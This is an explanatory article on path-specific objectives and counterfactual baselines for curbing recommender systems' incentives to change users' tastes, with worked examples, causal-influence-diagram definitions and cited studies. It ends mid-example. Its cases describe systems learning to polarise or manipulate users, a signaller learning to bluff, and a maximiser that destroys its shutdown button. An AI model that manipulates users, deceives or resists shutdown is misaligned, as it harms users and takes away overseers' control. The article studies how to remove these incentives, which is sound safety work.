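# Path-Specific Objectives and Counterfactual Baselines for AI Influence on Users

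## Why a system scored on user behaviour can gain by changing the user

Path-specific objectives and counterfactual baselines are methods for limiting how an AI system influences the people who use it. Both compare what happens to a person with what would have happened without the system's influence. The usual test case is a recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or products people see on a large platform. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that platforms converged on behaviour as their main evidence of what people want. They measure how long someone stays on an item and whether they finish it, share it or comment on it, and developers train the system to raise those numbers. But behaviour depends on the *user state* (the beliefs, preferences and other mental features that affect how a person acts and evaluates things), and the items shown can change that state. A system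 can therefore raise its score either by serving people better as they are or by changing them so that they engage more.

### One reader, two periods

Suppose a system shows a reader one item in each of two periods. Gardening items get 0.6 clicks on average in either period. Outrage items get 0.4 at first, and 0.9 once the reader has seen one. The system can choose among four plans.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total clicks |
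|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gardening, outrage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Outrage, gardening | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Outrage, outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Showing her outrage in both periods scores highest, by 0.1 clicks. The system loses 0.2 clicks in the first period but gains 0.3 in the second, because the outrage she saw first has changed her taste. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it and the score doesn't include her taste.

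In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical score), the clicks are the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system has observed to the item it shows next. The *planning horizon* is the number of periods over which training adds up the reward. With a horizon of one, the system shows gardening first (0.6 against 0.4 for outrage), and then gardening again, since the reader still has her old taste. With a horizon of two, it shows outrage both times. Developers often weight later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Showing outrage twice then scores higher than showing gardening twice when $0.4 + 0.9\gamma > 0.6 + 0.6\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds.

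Recommenders have traditionally been short-sighted in this sense, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement. It argues that such systems have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, or strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

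*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives one result in favour of keeping the horizon short and one case against it. The result covers a simple class of problems with two user states and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the switch worthwhile. The reader in the example meets this condition, with 0.9 clicks a period after the switch and 0.6 without it. The case against is clickbait, which earns more clicks immediately but then erodes the user's trust. A one-period system picks clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon would avoid it because the later losses count towards its score. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

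Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a learning algorithm found a plan like outrage twice. The system recommended 30 items to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked 40% of left-wing items and 10% of everything else. Seeing items from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a ceiling of 75%. With left-wing users, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session sampling their reactions. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing items, which they rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing items, which they had become more likely to click. The policy did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user, whom it could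 not usefully polarise, what he already liked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so their simulation is evidence about what a learner does when its recommendations can polarise users, not about whether recommendations polarise real readers. A simple comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing source, earned a similar number of clicks. Retraining still kept converging on the polarising policy, so the gain from changing users doesn't have to be large for a system to learn to do it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say it is unclear whether deployed systems manipulate anyone.

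### Why the reward is hard to repair

Penalising the system for manipulating the reader requires someone to specify which changes in her count as bad. This looks easy when the system makes her more outraged. But if it instead makes her more interested in local politics, with every number in the problem unchanged, many people would call the change an improvement. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that changing the story around a decision problem, without changing its mathematics, can reverse people's judgement of the influence, so the right objective may not be recoverable from the formal structure alone.

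Asking the reader doesn't settle the question either, because her answer depends on when she is asked. If clicks stand in for what she values, gardening twice is the best plan by her original taste (1.2, against 0.8 for outrage twice), but outrage twice is the best by her altered taste (1.8, against 1.2 for gardening twice). Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best as judged from every state the user could end up in.

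Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term *delicate state* for parts of the world like this, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate action can easily do harm. Political beliefs are their example. There may be no defensible ranking of them, encoding one may be unethical even if it exists, and the public may not trust a company's engineers to write it. Leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't help either, since the reader's taste was never in the reward and mattered only because it affected clicks. They propose removing whatever the system stands to gain by changing tastes, rather than specifying which tastes are good. This requires an exact definition of how much of the reward comes through the reader's taste.

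### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

A *causal graph* consists of variables connected by arrows that form no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A *structural causal model* adds a function for each variable, which computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and its own noise term. All randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this framework, which it takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to AI systems.

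Let $D$ be the plan (a pair of items), $X$ the reader's taste in the second period, $C_1$ and $C_2$ her clicks in the first and second periods, and $U = C_1 + C_2$ her total clicks. The structural function for taste sets $X = 1$ if the first item in $D$ is outrage and $X = 0$ otherwise. A second-period click occurs if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.6 for a gardening item, 0.4 for an outrage item when $X = 0$, or 0.9 for an outrage item when $X = 1$. First-period clicks work the same way, with thresholds of 0.6 for gardening and 0.4 for outrage.

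An *intervention*, written $do(X = 0)$, replaces the function for taste with the constant 0 and leaves every other function unchanged. It describes a reader whose taste stays the same whatever she sees. The *potential outcome* of a variable is the value it would take under an intervention, with the noise terms held fixed. So $X_d$ is the taste the same reader would have had on the same day under plan $d$.

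A *nested counterfactual* plugs one potential outcome into another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The nested counterfactual is how students would do in the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Nobody can observe that combination, but the model gives it a definite value, and it isolates the part of the decision's effect that occurs through attendance.

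The corresponding quantity for the reader is $U_{X_d}$, her total clicks if her taste responded to plan $d$ while everything else followed the plan actually in use. Let the actual plan be outrage twice and let $d$ be gardening twice. Then she sees two outrage items with her original taste, and the expected total is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Switching from gardening twice (1.2) to outrage twice would therefore lose 0.4 clicks if her taste stayed the same. The change in her taste adds 0.5, which brings the total to 1.3. Outrage beats gardening by 0.1 clicks only because it changes her taste.

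### The control incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph whose nodes are decisions (drawn as squares), chance variables (circles) and rewards (diamonds). A decision has no function that sets its value until the agent adopts a policy, and arrows into it mark what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram of the reader's case has a square for the plan, circles for her taste on arrival and her taste in the second period, and a diamond for the clicks in each period. Arrows run from the plan to both diamonds, since people click on what they see. The plan also has an arrow to her second-period taste, which has an arrow to the second-period clicks. Her taste on arrival has arrows to her later taste and to the first-period clicks, but no arrows point into it.

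An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable when changing that variable is a means to more reward. (The full name in the literature is "instrumental control incentive".) Everitt and colleagues define it with the nested counterfactual. There is a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

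where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is whatever the agent observes before deciding. The reader's case has a single optimal plan, outrage twice, and the two sides come to 0.8 and 1.3. So the incentive is there.

Checking this directly requires all the model's numbers, which designers rarely have. Carey and colleagues first stated a test that needs only the arrows. A diagram admits a control incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a reward. Half of the proof is almost immediate, because without such a path either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward. In both cases, forcing $X$ to respond to a different decision does not change the reward. For the other half, they take any diagram with such a path and build a model in which each variable along it copies the one before. The decision then affects the reward only through $X$, so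 the control incentive exists.

Saying that the diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some numbers would produce one, whereas a missing path rules the incentive out whatever the numbers. Suppose outrage items rose to 0.7 after exposure instead of 0.9. Showing outrage twice would earn 1.1, showing gardening twice would be optimal, and the reader's taste would make no difference to her gardening clicks, so the incentive would disappear even though the diagram stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a check on the policy that training actually produces. They ask whether the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. For the original reader it would, because outrage would stay at 0.4 and the system would settle on gardening.

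The definition also excludes variables the system cannot influence. A system would benefit from setting the reader's taste on arrival, because that taste affects clicks, but no arrow leads to it from the plan, so there is no control incentive. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but cannot bring it about. The definition excludes side effects too. If outrage items spoil the reader's evening but her evening doesn't affect clicks, there is no control incentive over her evening, even though the optimal plan spoils it.

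A control incentive differs slightly from intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good if it were also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Gardening followed by outrage normally earns 1.0. If the altered taste were guaranteed, it would earn 1.5, more than outrage twice, so by this definition the system served the first outrage item in order to change the reader. The graphical test for intention is the same as the one for a control incentive. But a control incentive is a fact about the set-up, across all optimal policies, whereas intention concerns the choice one agent made and, in the main version of the definition, what that agent believes about causes.

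Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams have limits: the designer has to know the causal structure, the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, and the theorem covers only a single decision. To apply it to a long series of recommendations, one can treat the whole policy as the decision, as with the reader's two-item plan, or fix a policy for the later steps and analyse the current one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) analyse one step at a time in *MONA*. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the last, while a learner that optimises only the immediate step has none over later ones. This is the horizon effect in graphical form. With a horizon of one, the second-period clicks are no longer part of the reward for the first choice, so the path through the reader's taste no longer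 reaches that reward. Paths within a single step remain, however. People read a post before deciding whether to like it, so even one post can get a like by first changing their mood.

### Two ways to take the gain away

The system has an incentive to change the reader's taste only if the items it shows affect her taste and her taste affects the score. Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about the first effect but can rewrite the score. One family of methods does this by changing which user state is used to evaluate the outcome. If both plans are scored by the taste the reader would have had under gardening twice, outrage twice earns 0.8 and gardening twice earns 1.2, so the system gains nothing by altering her taste. The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues defined in 2022 generalises this idea by counting only reward reached along paths that avoid the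 delicate state.

The other family keeps the reader's actual clicks in the score and subtracts a penalty for distance from a *natural trajectory*. This is the path her user state would follow under a *baseline*, the alternative course of events chosen for comparison. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues penalises departures from a set of preference changes that the designer trusts, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) caps how far and how fast preferences may diverge from those under a reference policy. If the penalty on the reader's altered taste is above 0.1, showing her gardening twice becomes the better plan.

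Both repairs result in the same two gardening items, but they create different incentives. Under a penalty, the reader's taste still affects the score, so the system gains by keeping her taste at the baseline. Ward and colleagues warn on the Alignment Forum that this could mean keeping a user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no incentive to keep her taste from changing, but also none to avoid changing it by accident.

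## Leaving out reward that passes through the user

A score that ignores changes in the reader's taste is one case of an older idea. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised a suggestion from Chris Olah. One of their examples is a machine that can rewrite the program that computes its reward. The machine should still pursue reward but gain nothing by rewriting the program.

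Let $A$ be the system's action, $C$ the outcome, $U(C)$ the value of that outcome, and $B$ the channel to ignore (the reward program, say, or the reader's taste). The proposal draws the action twice. One draw, from a probability distribution $d$, determines $B$ and nothing else. The other, from $d'$, determines the rest of the outcome:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

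Taylor and Olah call $d$ optimal if no $d'$ makes $v_d(d')$ higher than $v_d(d)$. This means that no other behaviour would do better if the channel stayed as it is under the system's present behaviour.

Suppose the system currently shows the reader outrage twice, which changes her taste. The rule holds that changed taste fixed when comparing plans, so gardening followed by outrage scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, against 1.3 for outrage twice. Showing outrage first is never optimal under this rule, because it gets 0.2 fewer clicks than gardening, and the rule doesn't count the later clicks gained by changing her taste. If the system shows gardening first, her taste stays as it was and gardening is also the better second item, so gardening twice is the only optimal plan.

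The rule gives stranger results when the best action depends circularly on the channel. Taylor and Olah give the example of a system with a shutdown button and four possible actions.

| Action | Does someone press the button? | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
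| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under the new rule, making 10 paperclips beats that, because keeping the button unpressed earns no credit. But if the system makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and given that press, shutting down would have been better. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and given no press, making paperclips would have been better. The only stable answer is to do each half the time. The system then actually scores 0 every time, since it shuts down when nobody has asked and makes paperclips when somebody objects. So the rule removes the incentive to destroy the button, but the resulting behaviour isn't much use. Taylor also tried a game with ten steps, and couldn't find a stable rule that stopped the system from making more paperclips after a press.

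A short reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested drawing the channel's value from a separate distribution over actions that the system doesn't optimise. This amounts to deleting the arrow from the action to the channel, and it avoids the circularity. Taylor and Olah's version has the advantage that the assumed channel matches what the system actually does. If the separate distribution consists of random actions that never lead anyone to press the button, the system assigns zero probability to a press and has no incentive to check for one.

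A commenter raised another objection three years later. Suppose the system buys a lottery ticket and presses the button itself unless it wins. An unpressed button then implies that the system won. If the rule values an action by what is likely *given* an unpressed button, buying the ticket looks like a sure win. Setting the button to unpressed by intervention avoids this, because the button's state is then no evidence about the lottery.

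Path-specific objectives use both the separate default and the intervention. *Human Control* (2023) describes a simple version for shutdown, called *causal indifference*. The system maximises the sum of two expected rewards, one for a world where someone has told it to shut down and one for a world where nobody has. Its actions can't change the weight on either world, so it prepares for the instruction but gains nothing by causing or preventing it.

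### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to problems with many steps. They name the two conditions that make a state delicate: it is *subtle* if a reward for it is hard to write, and *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily do it harm. Political beliefs and the reader's taste are subtle because nobody may be able to defend a ranking of them, or because people may not trust the designers to write one. Farquhar and colleagues give three more reasons why a state may be subtle:

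- The right reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, a system that tampers with the machinery can also remove the penalty for tampering.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading system that earns reward for moving an asset's price could be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may leave the state out on purpose, to keep roles separate. Judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

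The formal definition splits the state of the world at each step $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a *robust* part $S_t$, which the designers are content to let the system influence in any way that earns reward. Each part can affect the other at the next step. Removing the incentive to change $Z$ makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

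Deciding what to treat as delicate and what to treat as robust is a moral decision. For instance, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate in their simulated recommender but treat users' loyalty to the platform as robust, because they think building loyalty through good service is fine.

It can also be a hard technical decision. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) discusses a mobile game that sells weapons. The company can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace, so that she overrates the mace and buys one. Suppose the designers declare her ranking of the weapons delicate and score each match by what she would have bought with her original ranking. The match also taught her how to fight with a mace, and in the company's data the two changes always occur together. The data therefore fit both a model that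 predicts purchases from her ranking and one that predicts them from her skill. Under the second model, restoring her original ranking doesn't change the predicted purchase, so the manipulative match still scores well. More varied data would help, but the players whose data separate the two changes may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores how strong the mace is and buys it for its looks, and the system would then plan for everyone based on that artist.

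### Effects along selected paths

The next idea comes from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers often want to know how much of an effect travels by one route. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. One way to isolate the drug's own effect is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those off it. Pearl calls the difference a *controlled* direct effect. Another way is to ask what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, which gives the *natural* direct effect.

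The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug might work for him only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is then zero, because he takes no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at some positive dose isn't zero.

The natural version is the right one for a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. The new formula would remove only the path from the drug to the headache, so patients would still take aspirin for headaches with other causes. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would wrongly remove that aspirin too. Similarly, the reader's taste may change because of her friends or the news, and the natural version keeps those changes while removing the system's contribution.

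For the reader, with plan $d$, default plan $\bar d$ and second-period taste $X$, the natural direct effect on her clicks is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,X_{\bar d}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar d}].$$

If the default is gardening twice, the natural direct effect of outrage twice is the loss of 0.4 clicks found earlier. The natural indirect effect keeps the default plan but gives her the taste she would have had under the outrage plan. Here it is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because her changed taste doesn't affect her gardening clicks. The two effects add up to −0.4, but the total effect of switching to outrage is +0.1. The missing 0.5 comes from combining the new taste with the new plan, since the new taste adds clicks only if the system then serves outrage. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. A method that leaves out reward through taste must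 also leave out the effect of this combination, as the natural direct effect does.

With more variables, holding one fixed may not be enough. Suppose an outrage item also leads the reader to subscribe to an angry newsletter. The subscription brings clicks that the designers are willing to count, but it also changes her taste. So the calculation must use the subscription's value under the plan for those clicks, and its default value for her taste. Pearl's *path-specific effect* allows this by switching off arrows instead of fixing variables. The designers select the arrows that should carry the effect. Every other arrow passes on the value that the earlier variable would have had under the default. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

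### The objective and its incentive

A path-specific objective takes such an effect and trains a system to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues define it for one decision at a time. Let $a$ be the action to score, $\bar a$ the default action, and $\pi$ the policy that the system currently expects to follow afterwards. Let $G'$ be the causal graph without the arrows that run into the delicate state from the system's actions or from the robust state. The objective is the effect on total reward of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$, carried along $G'$ only. They prove that this equals

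$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a} - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}.$$

The first term is the total reward if the system takes $a$ while the delicate state has, at every step, the value it would have had under $\bar a$. This is because cutting the arrows from the system's conduct to $Z$ keeps the delicate state at its default values, while everything else responds to $a$ as usual. The second term is the total reward under the default. It is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

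In the reader example, we can treat the whole two-item plan as the action and gardening twice as the default. Her taste then stays at its original value in every calculation, so outrage twice scores 0.8 and gardening twice scores 1.2, as before. Either mixed plan scores 1.0, so the system chooses gardening both times.

Outrage would still alter the reader's taste, and her altered taste would still alter her clicks, but the score now uses the clicks she would have given with her default taste, and no arrow leads from the plan to her default taste. The best policy under the path-specific objective is therefore the best policy for ordinary reward in an imaginary world where what she sees doesn't affect her taste. In that world no directed path runs from the plan through her taste to a reward, so by the graphical test there is no control incentive.

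This argument uses only the arrows, so it holds even when the estimate of her default taste is poor. A poor estimate may lead to bad recommendations, but it doesn't restore the incentive. A system with a path-specific objective can still plan ahead about everything except the chosen variables, unlike the short-horizon learner that Farquhar and colleagues analysed in *MONA*.

### From the objective to a trained system

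In practice the procedure has five steps.

1. Decide which variables are delicate, and draw the causal graph.
2. Choose a default action for the present step and a policy for the steps after it.
3. Estimate how the delicate state would develop under that default, and *impute* those values, which means using them in place of the real ones.
4. Score each candidate action by the total reward it would bring with the imputed values. This requires a simulation or strong assumptions, because beyond a single step experiments alone can't determine the quantity.
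5. Train the system on these scores with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do the third step. They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two heuristics.

| Method | Value imputed for the reader's taste | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The taste she would develop under a trusted policy, such as random items | A simulation good enough to predict her response to that policy |
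| State rule | The taste given by an assumed pattern of change, such as a slow strengthening of her favourite interest | Knowledge of how tastes usually develop |
| Fixed state | Her taste as it is now, or as it was at the start | A record of it, and reason to expect little natural change |

The choice of default can affect what the system recommends. If the default is to pick both items at random, the reader's taste changes half the time, and an outrage item in the second period scores 0.65 on average, against 0.6 for gardening. The best plan by this score is gardening and then outrage, at 1.25. But the real reader still has her original taste after seeing gardening, so the plan scores only 1.0 with her. As with the shutdown button that nobody checks, the system has planned for a situation that its own behaviour doesn't produce. It can recover by rescoring the second item in the second period,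 when it can observe that her taste hasn't changed, which makes gardening the better item.

Whichever method designers use, the imputed value must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. Suppose the company estimates the reader's "natural" taste from a survey that she fills in after the first item. If that item is outrage, it changes her answers and therefore the imputed taste. The plan then affects the reward through the survey, and showing outrage twice scores 1.3 again.

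Farquhar and colleagues add that the imputed value shouldn't depend on the policy currently in training either, because otherwise the standard proofs that a learning algorithm settles on an answer no longer apply. In the shutdown game, for example, the assumed state of the button follows the system's own behaviour, so a learner that always switched to the better action would alternate forever between shutting down and making paperclips.

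Several earlier proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. Everitt and colleagues, for example, suggested training a separate model of a user's original preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, which is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, unaffected by earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if offered on its own. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that in practice this would mean learning from one post per user, which would leave much less training data and perhaps make the recommendations much worse.

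### Three small games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested a path-specific objective on two one-round games. In the first, a signaller knows whether it is strong (90% of the time) or weak, and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for acting according to its type, by defending when strong and retreating when weak. With no safeguard, it learned to defend every time, because a weak signaller gets 2 points by bluffing and only 1 by retreating. Sahbane and colleagues then removed the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's. The signaller's choice now affected only the point for acting according to its type, so it learned to be honest.

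In the second game, the signaller sees a number and sends a report, and another player bets on what the number is. The signaller's reward depends entirely on that bet. It usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. Removing the arrow stopped the deception but left the signaller with nothing to learn, since every policy scored the same. A path-specific objective doesn't distinguish deceiving people from informing or teaching them, so a tutoring system with the pupil's beliefs as its delicate state would probably have the same trouble. Recommenders have less of this problem, because people click on things that suit the tastes they already have.

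Sahbane and colleagues preferred *shielding*, which tests each candidate policy for deception before the system adopts it. In the second game, shielding found the best honest policy. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and their test checked every possible situation, which may not be feasible in larger problems.

Farquhar and colleagues explain their method with an example that has more than one step. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round takes too long and earns a small reward. On the short way, a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the agent could push him into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

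| Action | If he is on the path | If he is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Go the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Go the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | He falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

They compared three agents by the reward each one received and by a corrected reward that deducts 11 points for barging. The corrected reward represents what the designers want. In a game this simple, they could have trained the agents on the corrected reward, but for a truly delicate state nobody would know how to write one.

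| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then goes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Goes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Goes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent plans as if the person is on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, the short way earns no reward even if the agent barges first, so the agent goes the long way. This gives up 9 points of reward, as the designers intended.

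The third agent has the same objective but sometimes acts at random, so it occasionally barges by accident. At its next decision, the fixed state is the person's current position, the river. The short way is then worth 10 points, so the agent takes it. These accidents raise its average reward above 1, but the 11-point deduction brings its corrected reward down to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. Once the person is in the water, an agent that still went the long way would have a lower corrected reward.

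It is less clearly desirable for the reader. Suppose the system shows her an outrage item at random in the first period and her taste changes. If the fixed state is her current taste, outrage scores 0.9 in the second period against 0.6 for gardening, so the system shows her outrage again. If the fixed state is her original taste, outrage scores 0.4 and the system shows her gardening, although she would now click on outrage more often. Neither version gives the system a reason to change her taste deliberately, but the first continues to serve a taste that the system changed by accident.

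## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective ensures that the system gains nothing by changing the reader's taste, but the system could still change her taste or harm her. The example so far makes this easy to miss because, once the incentive was gone, the system showed her gardening twice and her taste stayed the same.

A second reader already likes outrage. She gives outrage items 0.7 clicks on average before she has seen one and 0.9 afterwards. Gardening items still get 0.6, and the default plan is still gardening twice.

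| Plan | Actual clicks | Path-specific score | Does her taste change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| Gardening, outrage | 1.3 | 1.3 | Not by the second period |
| Outrage, gardening | 1.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Outrage, outrage | 1.6 | 1.4 | Yes |

An ordinary system and a path-specific one both show her outrage twice. The path-specific score leaves out the 0.2 clicks that come from her changed taste, but outrage still scores highest without them. Removing the incentive therefore changes neither what she sees nor what happens to her taste. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the path-specific system doesn't intend the change in her taste, because intention also requires a path through her taste to the reward.

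Farquhar and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which the content that best fits a user's current outlook also radicalises him. A recommender could then radicalise him just by showing him what already interests him most.

A change in a user's preferences isn't necessarily harmful. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that people's preferences also change because they meet good arguments or evidence, and that designers shouldn't want to prevent this. A system can also harm someone without changing her preferences, for instance by keeping her up too late.

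### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this gap by assuming that the delicate state is *stable*, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A stable state can still be easy to manipulate. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

They also compare this to computer security. Some websites make people type out a phrase before deleting a project. This prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop an attacker, who can type the phrase too. A secret password helps against both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for states that are protected against accidents but not against attack, because these objectives remove the AI's incentive to attack a state but don't prevent it from changing the state by accident.

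A single bad case refutes stability. If outrage is bad for the second reader, she is such a case, since the system changes her taste merely by showing her what she likes. Proving stability is much harder. It can't hold for every possible behaviour, because a manipulable state is by definition one that some behaviour harms, and a system might adopt that behaviour for unrelated reasons. The proof would have to show that the system is unlikely to do so in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

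They think the assumption may be reasonable for states that designers can isolate, such as the machinery that computes the reward, and for states that already withstand competing pressures. They give political preferences as an example of the latter, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. This example seems weaker for recommenders than for political campaigns. Rival campaigns pull the same person in different directions, so their effects may partly cancel, but a recommender that gives each person what fits her may keep pulling her the way she already leans.

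Farquhar and colleagues use *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, to link instability to Armstrong and Gorman's post with the example of the game company and the mace. The second reader's actual taste has no effect on the path-specific score, but the two are still related. The average score is 1.35 for plans that change her taste and 1.25 for plans that don't. A system that searches for high scores will therefore tend to find plans that change her taste.

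Carey and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, warning that having no incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive over the proxy can produce the same decisions. Showing the second reader outrage is close to a proxy for changing her taste.

### Impact incentives

The control incentive can't express this problem, because it ignores side effects by design. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore defines an *impact incentive*, which covers any influence that comes with doing well, whether or not the influence is a means to reward. Let $W$ be the variable of concern, $\pi'$ a baseline policy, $\delta$ a measure of distance and $c$ a threshold. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

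$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c,$$

where $W^{\pi}$ and $W^{\pi'}$ are the values of $W$ under the two policies, with the same noise terms.

For the readers, let $W$ be taste in the second period, let the baseline be gardening twice, and let the distance be 1 if taste under the plan differs from taste under the baseline and 0 if they match. For the second reader, the best plan under the path-specific objective is outrage twice, which always changes her taste, so the distance is 1 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. For the first reader, the best plan is gardening twice, so the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

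Carey also gives a graphical test. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to $W$ and from the decision to a reward. If the decision can't affect $W$, then $W$ is the same under every policy. If the decision can't affect any reward, then every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both paths exist, one can build a model in which $W$ and the reward both copy the decision. The only optimal decision then gives $W$ a different value than a baseline that makes the opposite decision would.

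The test for an impact incentive, unlike the test for a control incentive, doesn't require a path from $W$ to the reward. Path-specific objectives work by removing that path from the score, so they can't rule out an impact incentive. The test rules out very little for a recommender, because a recommender's choices affect both people's tastes and its reward. Finding out whether an impact incentive exists, and how large it is, requires the model's numerical values.

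An impact incentive also isn't evidence of harm. If the baseline were to show the first reader outrage twice, showing her gardening instead would count as an impact on her taste.

### Incentives that the diagram leaves out

In the cases so far, the incentive was gone and the influence came from side effects. An incentive can also seem to be gone because the diagram covers only part of the system.

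Carey's example is Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward to expect after each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole learner as the agent, the graphical test finds a possible control incentive over the next state of the world. If it treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, that incentive disappears, because this part's reward is the estimate and no arrow leads from the next state to the estimate. The learner does the same thing in both cases. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same problem in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, for systems where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it has no control incentive under the formal definition.

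Krueger and colleagues tested this experimentally with a small game that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

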